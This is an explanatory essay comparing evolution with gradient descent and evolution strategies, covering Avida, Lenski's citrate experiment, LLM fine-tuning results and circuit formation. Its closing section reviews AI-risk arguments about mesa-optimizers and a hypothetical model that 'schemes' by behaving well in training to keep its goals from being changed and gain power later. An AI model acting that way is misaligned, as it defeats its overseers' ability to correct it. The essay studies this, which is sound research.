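Selection didn't always act on one mutation at a time, since eight of the 111 steps combined two or three mutations. But the step that completed EQU was a single mutation in 19 of the 23 successful populations and a double mutation in the other four, so completing EQU usually didn't require simultaneous mutations.

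The finished program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed its ability to perform EQU. But 22 of those 35 were also necessary for easier functions that the program could still perform, so looking only at the finished program can wrongly suggest that all 35 had to appear together.

### Bacteria that began to use citrate

In 1988, Lenski also started a long experiment with living bacteria, using 12 populations of *E. coli* descended from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move a small sample of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that one population evolved the ability to use citrate after 15 years, and none of the others had done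 so after 30.

The trait might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or a fairly ordinary mutation that works only after certain earlier ones. Blount, Borland and Lenski used regularly frozen samples to restart evolution from different points in the successful population's history (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, 2008). If the trait needed only one rare mutation, it would be equally likely to evolve from any starting point.

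Blount and his coauthors found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among another 9 trillion cells grown from 60 bacteria sampled during the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved the trait significantly more often. The researchers concluded that at least one mutation had made the trait easier to evolve by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before citrate use appeared in the original population.

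In 2012, Blount, Barrick and colleagues used genome sequences to identify the mutation that first allowed the bacteria to use citrate. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. A duplication placed a copy of it next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on in the presence of oxygen. The bacteria already had the chemistry for digesting citrate, so this single mutation connected large working components by adding a new switch.

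The earlier mutations have been harder to identify. Quandt and colleagues reported in 2015 that one of them changed an enzyme called citrate synthase. This mutation was useful on its own because it improved growth on acetate, another food source, and it later helped the first weak citrate users survive. But in 2018, Leon and colleagues wrote that the full set of events leading to citrate use was still unknown. They also argued that timing mattered, because a lineage had to keep its potential to evolve the trait until competition within the population subsided. Weak citrate users can easily lose to competitors while more beneficial mutations are still spreading through an asexual population.

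Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich argued in 2016 that the trait was not especially rare. They grew *E. coli* with citrate and very little other food, which made any ability to use citrate a great advantage. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within as few as 12 generations, and concluded that the long wait in Lenski's experiment was caused by its conditions.

Part of this dispute is about the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out that people use it both for an unlikely event and for an event that depends on an earlier one. The faster experiments are strong evidence that citrate use isn't inherently rare, but they don't explain why later bacteria evolved it more often than earlier ones under the same replay conditions.

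Citrate use is a fairly mild case of parts that only work together. It needed some preparatory mutations, but at least one of them, like most of the components, already had other uses. The Avida runs that rewarded only EQU are a much harder test.

### Changing every weight at random

Organisms and networks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to isolate the effect of changing everything at once. A better test is to train networks with methods that change every weight simultaneously but choose the changes at random. Two families of methods do this:

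- Genetic algorithms add random noise to copies of the best networks so far and test the results.
- Evolution strategies also test noisy copies, but then move one central network by a weighted average of the noise. The better a copy performed, the more its noise counts.

Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies can behave differently at a saddle point. Suppose the score is the product *ab*, both parameters are exactly zero, and the noise added to each is typically about 0.1. A genetic algorithm with 1,000 copies keeps the best pair, in which *a* and *b* typically have the same sign and a size of around 0.2, so it leaves the saddle point immediately. Evolution strategies give equal weight to copies in which both parameters rose and copies in which both fell, so the average update is zero, as it is for gradient descent. Only chance imbalances between these copies move the network away.

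A score with a sudden jump is more like the bacterium that needs two enzymes. Suppose the score is 1 if *a* and *b* are both above 1, and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent starting from zero has no slope to follow. If the noise has a typical size of 0.5, each part passes the threshold in about one copy in 44, and both pass it in about one in 1,900. A population of a few thousand will usually contain a working pair, and both methods can then move toward it.

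Random simultaneous changes can therefore assemble parts that are useless alone, as the original forum comment claimed gradient descent can. But they do so by chance, and the odds fall quickly as the number of parts grows. With six parts, only about one copy in seven billion would work.

### Games and a misleading maze

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a simple genetic algorithm on networks with more than four million weights, then the largest anyone had evolved this way. Each generation had about 1,000 networks. The algorithm added noise to every weight and did not combine weights from different parents.

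The genetic algorithm scored higher than each of three established methods on six of 13 Atari games. Two of the methods, DQN and A3C, used backpropagation, and the third was an evolution strategy. The comparison was rough, partly because DQN trained on 200 million frames of play and the genetic algorithm on a billion.

The researchers also tried random search, which generated new networks from scratch and kept the best one. This also sets all the weights at once, but it never builds on an earlier success. The genetic algorithm beat it on all 13 games, and clearly on nine, which shows the value of accumulating improvements. Surprisingly, random search beat DQN on three games. In *Frostbite*, one random network made the player's character jump back and forth across moving ice to build an igloo, then go inside for a large reward.

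Such and colleagues suggest that good solutions to some of these games are common near the starting weights. If so, the games are a weak test of whether a method can assemble a complicated mechanism. A network can carry out a long sequence of moves without many internal parts that only work together.

The choice of direction may have mattered more in another task, teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. The genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and did slightly worse. Both methods changed every weight at once, but evolution strategies estimate a gradient by averaging over the whole population. The researchers didn't determine whether this caused the gap.

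They also built a maze in which a robot earned more reward the closer it got to the goal in a straight line. The direct route led into dead ends, so the robot had to move away from the goal before reaching it. The genetic algorithm got stuck in a dead end. Evolution strategies and two methods that used backpropagation also failed.

A version of the genetic algorithm did reach the goal when it ignored the reward and used novelty search, which favors networks whose behavior differs from anything seen before. Changing what counted as success helped it get past harmful intermediate stages. The ability to change all the weights together wasn't enough, since every method in the comparison had it.

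### Mutations that do less damage

Adding the same amount of noise to every weight can easily ruin a network, because some weights affect the output far more than others. In *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, Lehman and colleagues (2017) proposed dividing each weight's random change by the output's sensitivity to that weight.

Suppose a network's output has a sensitivity of 10 to one weight and 0.1 to another. Changing each weight by 0.01 would alter the output by 0.1 and 0.001, respectively. Dividing each change by the weight's sensitivity makes the changes 0.001 and 0.1, so each alters the output by 0.01. Lehman and colleagues report that mutations scaled this way made a simple genetic algorithm much more effective on tasks that need deep or recurrent networks, which random changes easily break.

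The method uses slopes to set how far each weight moves but picks the direction at random. The slopes describe changes in the network's output, not its score, so they don't show whether a mutation will help. They also treat each weight separately, so changes that are safe individually can still do damage together, for the same reason that cross terms can disrupt a large gradient step.

### Fine-tuning language models without backpropagation

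In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used random noise to fine-tune (further train) existing language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. Researchers had long assumed that this would not work for networks with billions of parameters. Each round tested only 30 noisy copies of the model, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies of much smaller networks.

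The main task was Countdown, in which the model uses arithmetic on a given set of numbers to reach a target. The researchers compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question, then follows a gradient that makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose by 36 percentage points with evolution strategies and by 18 to 21 points with the reinforcement learning methods.

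In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two smaller models. They used the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO did better than evolution strategies in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. The Countdown results for the models that both groups tested suggest why the groups' findings differed.

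| Model | Group | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, the two groups got nearly the same result from evolution strategies but very different results from GRPO. The original advantage may therefore have come more from how well GRPO was set up than from random changes to the weights. In a third comparison, on a four-billion-parameter model, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, got 75.1 percent on Countdown from 100 rounds of evolution strategies and 74.5 percent from GRPO. These results seem to show that evolution strategies can come close to GRPO on tasks like these, but not that they are generally better.

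### Where the useful direction comes from

This success makes sense because evolution strategies do not rely on any one random change being right. Together, the changes give a noisy estimate of the gradient. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove that when the noise is small enough, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had already measured how closely the two agree when training a network to recognize handwritten digits.

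The noise grows with the number of weights. For a table of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives the variance from one random perturbation as (*mn* + 1) times the squared length of the gradient. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the random part of the estimate is therefore about 1,000 times as long as the gradient. Averaging over 30 copies reduces the length of the random part by a factor of only about 5.5.

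Hoy and colleagues measured the effect of this noise by training their model on four tasks in a row. They give a formula for how far the weights should move if nearly all the movement is a random walk. The squared distance is

α²*d*T/N,

where α is the learning rate, *d* the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies. With their learning rate of 0.00075, 30 copies and about four billion weights, the predictions agree almost exactly with what they measured.

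| Rounds of evolution strategies | Predicted distance | Measured distance | Distance with GRPO after the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 122 | 122.8 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 150 | 150.0 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 173 | 173.0 | 1.8 |

Nearly all the movement under evolution strategies was therefore random. Even a useful component ten times as long as GRPO's whole first update would have added less than one percent to the distance after the first task. The model still worked after so much random movement because most directions have little effect on any given task. But the harm did build up, and after all four tasks the model's score on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while the GRPO model's had risen slightly. Abdi and colleagues also saw earlier abilities decline with evolution strategies but remain stable with GRPO.

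These measurements fit poorly with the idea that changing many weights at once makes a method powerful. GRPO left about 88 percent of the weights almost unchanged, possibly in part because of rounding, while evolution strategies noticeably changed more than 96 percent. Both methods reached similar accuracy, and GRPO did less damage elsewhere. The useful progress came from a small, directed part of the update, and most of the simultaneous changes contributed nothing.

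### Why 30 copies can be enough

Qiu and colleagues suggest that small populations work because fine-tuning a trained model depends on relatively few directions in weight space. How researchers score the copies also matters. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) examines why some experiments succeeded with a single perturbation while others seemed to need about 30 copies.

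If each answer counts only as right or wrong, two noisy copies often get the same total score, so comparing them provides no information. Many implementations also rescale the scores in each round to a standard spread, which can exaggerate tiny differences when there are only two copies. Cho and Han turned off this rescaling, and two copies were then enough to improve several models that could already do the tasks reasonably well. They don't claim that two copies are enough in general.

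A model that almost never succeeds is a harder case. Suppose it answers one question in 10,000 correctly, and each round tests 30 copies on 200 questions each. In more than half the rounds, every copy would score zero, so the reward would give no direction for improvement. The Avida populations faced the same problem when only EQU earned energy.

Training from scratch also seems to need far more copies than fine-tuning does. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from random starting weights with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of two did much worse than larger ones, even with the same training text in each step. To make the large populations practical, they built each table of noise from two short random lists. According to the formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, this increases the variance by only about 0.4 percent for a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights.

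The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation, but took about 180 times as much computing time. The two networks also had different designs, and the transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent, which engineers rarely choose for language models. The result shows that directions estimated from random noise can train a language model from scratch, but not that they build better mechanisms than backpropagation does.

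### The missing test on networks

None of these experiments on networks used a task whose parts were known to be useless alone. The maze experiment tested harmful intermediate behavior, but nobody identified which parts of the network had to change. The fine-tuned models already had most of the machinery for arithmetic and reading, and a model trained from scratch on text can improve by learning common letters and words first. Researchers measured the final scores and how the weights moved, but didn't check when particular circuits formed.

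A direct test could use the task with repeated random tokens, where a previous-token head and an induction head help only in combination. Researchers could train the same small transformer with ordinary gradient descent, with gradient updates to one head at a time, and with random noise applied to both heads at once. If updating one head at a time worked about as well as ordinary training and random noise took far longer, the advantage would come from following the gradient's direction. If updating one head at a time failed, the result would be much stronger evidence than any experiment has given so far that the parts need to change in the same step.

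## Observations of language models during training

Researchers don't choose which mechanisms a language model develops, so they can't decide in advance which parts will depend on each other. But they can save checkpoints (copies of the weights at different points in training) and search them for early stages of a mechanism found in the finished model. The best-known example is induction heads, which depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

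### The bump in the loss curve

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training, ranging from a one-layer model to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. It measured how much each model gained from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the right 50th token.

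Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss curve flattened steadily except for a small bump at that time. One-layer models, which cannot contain a two-layer circuit, had no bump, and earlier text did little to improve their predictions.

The shared timing is weak evidence that one change caused the other, especially since most of the models saw the same text in the same order. Olsson and her coauthors therefore changed the architecture. An attention head normally weights earlier tokens by comparing the current token with a "key" for each one. In the changed version, each key mixed a token's own key with the previous token's, in proportions that training could adjust. This gave every head a built-in substitute for the previous-token head. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, and two-layer models learned to do so sooner than unmodified ones.

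This result is the most directly relevant to parts that only work together. Like the clamping experiments, it shows that a missing part can delay the rest, but it does not show whether the parts must change in the same step.

In small models that had only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement in prediction that came from earlier text. Olsson and her coauthors did not repeat this test on their largest models, and they call the evidence for those models mainly correlational. Other multi-layer circuits might have formed in them at the same time as the induction heads.

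The transition was also less sudden than it looks on a graph. The small models processed about a million tokens per step, so the transition lasted about 2,500 steps, or a quarter of their training. That is plenty of time for parts to grow by following their gradients. For the larger models, checkpoints were saved at doubling intervals, so at most one or two fall within the transition, too few to show how the heads changed during it.

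### The order in which parts appear

More recent studies use open models whose developers publish their checkpoints. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each have about a billion active parameters. Previous-token heads and induction heads appeared within the first 0.3 to 2.1 percent of training in all three.

Attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, became common later than induction heads. OLMo 1B had induction heads by 23 billion training tokens, but sinks didn't make up half of its heads until 264 billion. The figures for OLMoE were 20 billion and 419 billion. Not all specialized heads therefore form during the early bump.

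In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7 to 70 percent between two neighboring checkpoints. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the checkpoints are 70,000 training steps apart, so the heads could have changed gradually.

Xu also found that the heads the circuit relied on changed. The induction heads present when the circuit formed and those present at the end had an overlap of about 0.3 (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either). If each group had 20 heads, they would share nine or ten. Some early induction heads turned into sinks and stopped contributing. Others began detecting repeated tokens instead, and the circuit still depended on them.

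This turnover makes it harder to reconstruct how a circuit formed. A head in the finished circuit may have developed with support from another head that later took on a different role. A researcher who traces only the final heads would miss that other head and might conclude that the surviving one developed on its own.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a mechanism with more parts. The model sees a list of sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints, and has to label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, the circuit works roughly as follows:

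1. About 20 "writer" heads copy the class of each sentence (compliment or complaint) to the position of its label.
2. About 90 "reader" heads look for labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels toward the output.
3. A signal called the gate controls the readers. If no label has appeared twice, they look mostly at the first token and favor no label.

The writers and readers resemble the bacterium's two enzymes in that, for this task, neither is useful without the other, because the readers match the class that the writers store. To find out when the circuit forms, Gao and Gao tested checkpoints of two other models, OLMo-2 1B and 7B.

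| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a label that has repeated | Present at the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | Present at the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
| Holding back when no label has repeated | Appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Present at the first checkpoint |
| Matching sentences by class | Absent after 4 trillion tokens | Present by 630 billion tokens |

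Gao and Gao conclude that the abilities appear in the order listed, as the circuit's dependencies require, but neither model shows the whole order. Copying appears before holding back only in the 1B model, and matching arrives last only in the 7B model. Each result comes from just 30 prompts. Copying was already present at the first checkpoints, which come well after the stage at which Olsson's models formed induction heads, so the checkpoints don't show it emerging.

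The order supports the idea that training adds new abilities to ones that are already useful, since copying repeated labels helps without class matching. It is less informative about the writer and reader heads, because the tests measured what those heads achieve together and can't show whether one group developed before the other.

The 1B model is also a rare recorded case of a mechanism that did not form. The model's size alone probably doesn't explain this, because Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, though with different tests. The gradient toward the mechanism may have been too weak, or training may have put the same weights to other uses.

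Gao and Gao also trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial version of the task. When copying the matching label always gave the right answer, none of six runs produced a gate. They then made the right label unpredictable whenever no label had repeated, so copying no longer helped on those prompts. A gate formed in all four runs that learned the task. In this experiment, training produced a gate only when the gate lowered the loss.

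### Sudden scores from gradual changes

A score can jump even though every part behind it changes gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, gives induction heads as an example. In controlled experiments, many heads slowly become better at induction, and their contributions, which largely add up, together produce a sharp transition.

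For example, suppose ten heads each raise the score of the right answer, and each head's contribution grows steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The only wrong answer starts 5 points ahead. The model gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's.

| Training completed | Contribution of each head | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
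|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | 0.7 percent | 5.01 |
| 30 percent | 0.3 | 12 percent | 2.13 |
| 50 percent | 0.5 | 50 percent | 0.69 |
| 70 percent | 0.7 | 88 percent | 0.13 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 99.3 percent | 0.01 |

Each head changes gradually, but if researchers record only whether the model's top answer is right, its score on this question jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through training. With 100 heads and a wrong answer that starts 50 points ahead, the probability of the right answer also rises quickly, from 12 to 88 percent within 4 percent of training.

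But the loss in the table falls from the beginning. Parts whose effects add together can therefore explain a sudden rise in accuracy, while a long plateau in the loss followed by a drop fits parts whose effects multiply.

The induction experiment by Singh and colleagues seems to involve both parts that add up and parts that need each other. In the finished network, the strongest induction head alone gave about 98 percent accuracy, and so did all the other heads without it. This is good evidence that the heads add up and can substitute for one another. The clamping experiments suggested that the plateau came largely from sub-circuits whose learning depended on each other. The survey's emphasis on addition fits how the heads relate to each other better than how the steps that each head depends on do.

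The circuit in Qwen3-4B also combines many small contributions. Removing the 20 strongest readers reduced the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.74, while removing any single reader reduced it by at most 0.09. When Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 and amplified the other three, the model recovered only part of the lost advantage, so the readers were not simply copies of each other.

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly partly because of how researchers score them. If an answer has ten tokens, errors on different tokens are independent, and only perfect answers count, then raising the accuracy on each token from 80 to 95 percent raises the score from about 11 to 60 percent. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some cases but not all, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures, including the loss on individual examples.

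### Sudden changes behind a smooth loss

A model can learn individual skills suddenly even when its loss curve is smooth, because the curve averages over thousands of different predictions. If the model learns many skills along S-shaped curves that rise at different times, the sum of those curves can look almost perfectly smooth.

Changes can also cancel. If the loss on one token falls by 1 and the loss on another rises by 0.9, the average falls by only 0.05. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured this in language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. Their measure of cancellation is

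1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the sizes of the changes.

A measure of how much changes in tokens' losses cancel out is 0 when every loss moves in the same direction and 1 when the changes cancel completely. Early in training, progress on the average loss slowed abruptly while this measure rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. That increase alone makes average progress ten times slower, whereas the typical change per token shrank by only a third. A nearly flat average can therefore hide large improvements on some text and large setbacks on other text. The gradients from different examples also opposed each other, so they can add up to very little push toward a part that would help with one kind of text.

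Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find changes that the average hides. It separates the loss by example and also by direction in parameter space, where a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to many weights. The method has four steps:

1. At each checkpoint, find the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, leaving out directions already found. Discard those along which the loss rises over the whole of training.
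2. For each example, multiply the slope of its loss along a direction by the distance the weights moved in that direction before the next checkpoint. Add a correction for curvature.
3. Sum these changes over training to get a separate loss curve for each example and direction.
4. Group the examples whose curves change in similar ways at similar times.

Suppose the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions, and the slope of an example's loss is −2 along the first and 1.9 along the second. If we ignore curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.19. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.01, while POLCA records both changes.

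Kangaslahti and her coauthors tested POLCA on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, such as the tens and the hundreds. POLCA also picked out the examples that require carrying. In 907 + 526, for instance, the tens digit is 3 instead of 2 because of the 1 carried from 7 + 6. The model must both add the tens digits and carry the 1 to get that digit right, and the ordinary loss curve mixes the two skills.

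A breakthrough along one direction in POLCA can show when a pattern of changes across all the weights started to help, but not that changing the weights separately would have failed to improve the loss. The slope along a direction is a weighted sum of the slopes for the individual weights. Only the curvature correction can include effects of moving weights together, and Kangaslahti and colleagues report that it made little difference in practice.

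### Parts waiting for other parts

Very small language models seem to learn in stages. A transformer with about three million parameters first learns which token tends to follow which. It then starts to use position and learns common phrases of two to four tokens. Later, one head comes to attend almost entirely to the previous token, and at about the same time other heads begin to do something like induction. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise reports that the induction circuit develops over two stages of a small model's training, after the model has learned simpler patterns.

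The simpler explanation for these stages is that some abilities need parts that aren't ready yet, even though the stages can look like sudden reorganizations of the whole network. Phrases are hard to learn without information about position, and an induction head is of little use without information about previous tokens. Each ability then improves along its own S-shaped curve, which starts to rise when the parts it needs become strong enough. The boundaries between stages would be rather blurred, as they seem to be, because a part can be useful to others before it is finished.

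If this reading is right, supplying a missing part early should make the next stage start earlier, as happened when Olsson and colleagues mixed the keys of neighboring tokens. The reading is compatible with some stages being easy to evolve. Learning common word pairs, for example, improves predictions immediately.

Other records described by Barez and colleagues suggest that parts can form before the ability researchers are tracking. In one kind of language model, attention heads that follow grammatical relations appeared before the model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing those heads delayed the improvement. But the heads appeared during a sharp drop in training loss, so they were probably already useful for predicting words.

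Circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, so they seem more like parts that developed before they were useful. However, a plateau in one measure doesn't rule out small benefits for other predictions.

Parts can also change function. According to the survey, some induction heads later become heads that carry a compact description of the task the model is doing. Training didn't have to build those heads from nothing for the later function, because they were already useful for copying repeated text.

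### Whether a part had a useful slope

If a clear previous-token head appears at an earlier checkpoint than any induction head, that doesn't establish that the previous-token head developed without a partner, like enzyme A in a bacterium without enzyme B. "No induction head" usually means that no head has passed a threshold. Xu, for example, counts a head as part of the induction circuit only if it attends at least 50 times as strongly to the right position as to a typical other one. A head well below that level would count as absent but could still give the previous-token head a useful slope, as a small *b* does for *a*.

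The previous-token head could also have grown because it helped to predict common phrases, because another head used its output, or because of random drift. Each explanation could produce the same sequence of checkpoints. Seeing both heads appear together wouldn't show that they had to change in the same steps either, since parts that change in alternating steps can also grow over the same period.

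Closely spaced checkpoints would help show when the parts formed, but not why. Researchers can recompute the gradient at a saved checkpoint, but the gradient for a head combines everything the head does for the model. To find how much of it depends on a particular partner, they would have to remove the weak early version of that partner and compute the gradient again. They could also restart training from that checkpoint with and without the partner, much as Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from frozen bacteria. Either test would have to cover early partners that later took on other roles, and these may not appear in the finished circuit.

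## What the comparison is used to argue about AI risk

Writers on AI risk compare gradient descent with evolution to predict what training might build without anyone intending it. Some argue that networks could develop their own internal search for ways to reach a goal, and others that gradient descent would have difficulty building such a search. The comparison is also used to argue about whether a dangerous algorithm could develop undetected and whether general reasoning would appear suddenly. Each argument depends on an assumption about parts that only work together, but few of these assumptions concern whether all parameters change at once.

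### Algorithms that evolution could not reach

The original LessWrong commenter inferred that gradient descent can build algorithms that evolution can't, possibly including dangerous mesa-optimizers. This inference depends on the premise that changing all parameters at once gives gradient descent an advantage, which the arithmetic of small steps doesn't support.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which introduced the idea of mesa-optimizers, classes both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as local search. It argues that either can reach a learned algorithm only along a path of roughly steady improvement. It adds that optimization algorithms are complex, so a large portion of one might have to be present before performance improves at all. The paper doesn't rely on the fact that gradient descent changes all parameters at once.

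The paper's main reason for expecting internal search is that search can adapt to each new situation, whereas training has to tune fixed rules for every situation in advance. In its toy model, training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The task has N situations that each need a different policy. Building an internal search that contributes *x* bits in each situation costs *f*(*x*) bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations. The total for each situation is

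(P − *f*(*x*))/N + *x*.

The paper doesn't specify *f*(*x*). Suppose it is *x*² plus a fixed 400 bits for parts that do nothing until all of them are present. With N situations, the best search contributes N/2 bits to each, and it beats having no search once N is above 40. At N = 100, the net gain is 21 bits per situation. But a process that moves in small steps has to use 400 bits on those parts before it gains anything. The formula identifies the best design but doesn't show whether a series of improvements leads to it.

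*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* also disputes the benefit. Training selects for the best result within a fixed amount of computation, for example at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Search uses some of that computation, and a bundle of learned rules might use it better. *Risks from Learned Optimization* partly agrees, arguing that a penalty on computing time should discourage mesa-optimizers.

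The 2019 paper also gives a reason why mesa-optimizers are more likely under evolution than under deep learning. Evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly, so a compact method such as search has an advantage over a long list of specific responses. Deep learning sets each weight directly, so it lacks this pressure toward compact methods.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a different conclusion from the same bottleneck in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution had to store its results in 3 billion DNA letters, about 750 megabytes, and gained only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent computes a slope for each of billions of parameters on every batch of text, so it can learn far more patterns. The extra information comes from the slopes,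 so this argument depends on having a direction for each change.

Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" is that the language models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structures. They don't claim that gradient descent finds deeper patterns than natural selection does. In a footnote, they add that natural selection can sometimes find deeper and more powerful tricks, because it tries out different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts parameters within a fixed design.

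Gradient descent can build on benefits far too small for selection to act on, but mutations sometimes cross gaps where the gradient is zero. Each procedure can therefore reach some mechanisms that the other probably can't, so finding a greater number of patterns doesn't necessarily mean finding a wider class of algorithms.

### Goals that help only when complete

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same online material, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the usefulness of intermediate stages matters in both evolution and gradient descent. They argue that gradient descent tends to pick up whatever mechanisms most easily produce "immediately-more-useful behavior".

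Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a squirrel that hoards nuts. Hoarding as part of a plan to survive the winter and reproduce would require concepts of winter, eating and mating, and the links between them. An instinct to hide nuts works without any of these, so it evolved first. They think it fairly likely that an AI trained by gradient descent would also acquire many shallow drives, and that a more capable system would inherit a messy set of goals from them. In this argument, the dependence between parts affects what training builds first.

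In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether gradient descent's small steps could produce "scheming", in which a model performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. In an example he discusses from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, a model wants gold coins within each episode, the period over which training rewards its actions. Training then removes the time limit from this goal, so the model wants coins forever. This gives it a reason to behave as its trainers want, because otherwise they might change its goal.

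Carlsmith objects that gradient descent can't jump straight to the new goal, because each small change along the way has to increase the reward. Caring about a slightly longer period might achieve nothing if the model still couldn't escape modification within that period. He considers this a relatively strong objection but doesn't rule out that a network with enough parameters offers a gradual route.

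A simple calculation shows what such a route would need. Suppose the model can pursue its own goal now, for a benefit of 1, or do what training rewards and keep its goal for later, for a benefit of 100. It compares 1 with 100*wm*, where *w* is the weight it gives to the future and *m* is how well its planning connects good behavior now with the later benefit. If *m* is 1 and the model always picks the larger number, raising *w* doesn't change its behavior until *w* reaches 0.01, so gradient descent has no slope to follow below that point.

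If the model's choices are partly random, there is a slope. Suppose it does what training rewards with probability

1 / (1 + exp(10 − 1000*wm*)).

With *m* at 1, this probability rises from about 0.005 percent when *w* is zero to 0.012 percent when *w* is 0.001, and to 50 percent when *w* is 0.01. The slope is weak at first because the model produces the rewarded behavior only about once in 22,000 attempts. If *w* and *m* are both zero, changing either one alone does nothing, as with *a* and *b* at the saddle point. The change in Hubinger's example is therefore much easier if the model already plans well for other reasons. Carlsmith likewise thinks the task becomes harder if training must also build the machinery for this kind of reasoning.

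Carlsmith takes another route to scheming more seriously. A model might develop a long-term goal because pursuing it happens to earn reward, and separately learn how its own training works because that knowledge is useful. Scheming could begin once both are present, although neither developed for that purpose. The objection about small steps doesn't apply, just as it wouldn't apply to the bacterium if enzyme A already had another use. He thinks a weaker point is the assumption that the model would develop a sufficiently ambitious long-term goal.

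Both routes depend on step size and direction. Hubinger's route also depends on whether a small change brings a small benefit. If it brings none, updating all the weights at once doesn't help.

### Loops written out layer by layer

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* argues that internal optimizers are unlikely, because gradient descent sets the direction of each weight's change separately, while the repetitions of a loop depend on one another. The draft also disputes the prediction in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that a preference for simple algorithms will favor search. A search program is short in a programming language that has loops, but not in a network where every repetition has to be written out.

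How hard this is depends on whether a few repetitions are useful without the rest. Suppose that each of six layers removes a fraction *a*ᵢ of whatever error remains. Starting from an error of 1, the final error is

(1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) · … · (1 − *a*₆).

If the loss is half the square of this error, every layer has a full slope of −1 even when all the fractions are zero. The six layers together halve the error in about 0.22 units of time, compared with 0.69 for one layer. They also receive the same gradient because each is reducing the same error, so they can develop similar computations without a coincidence.

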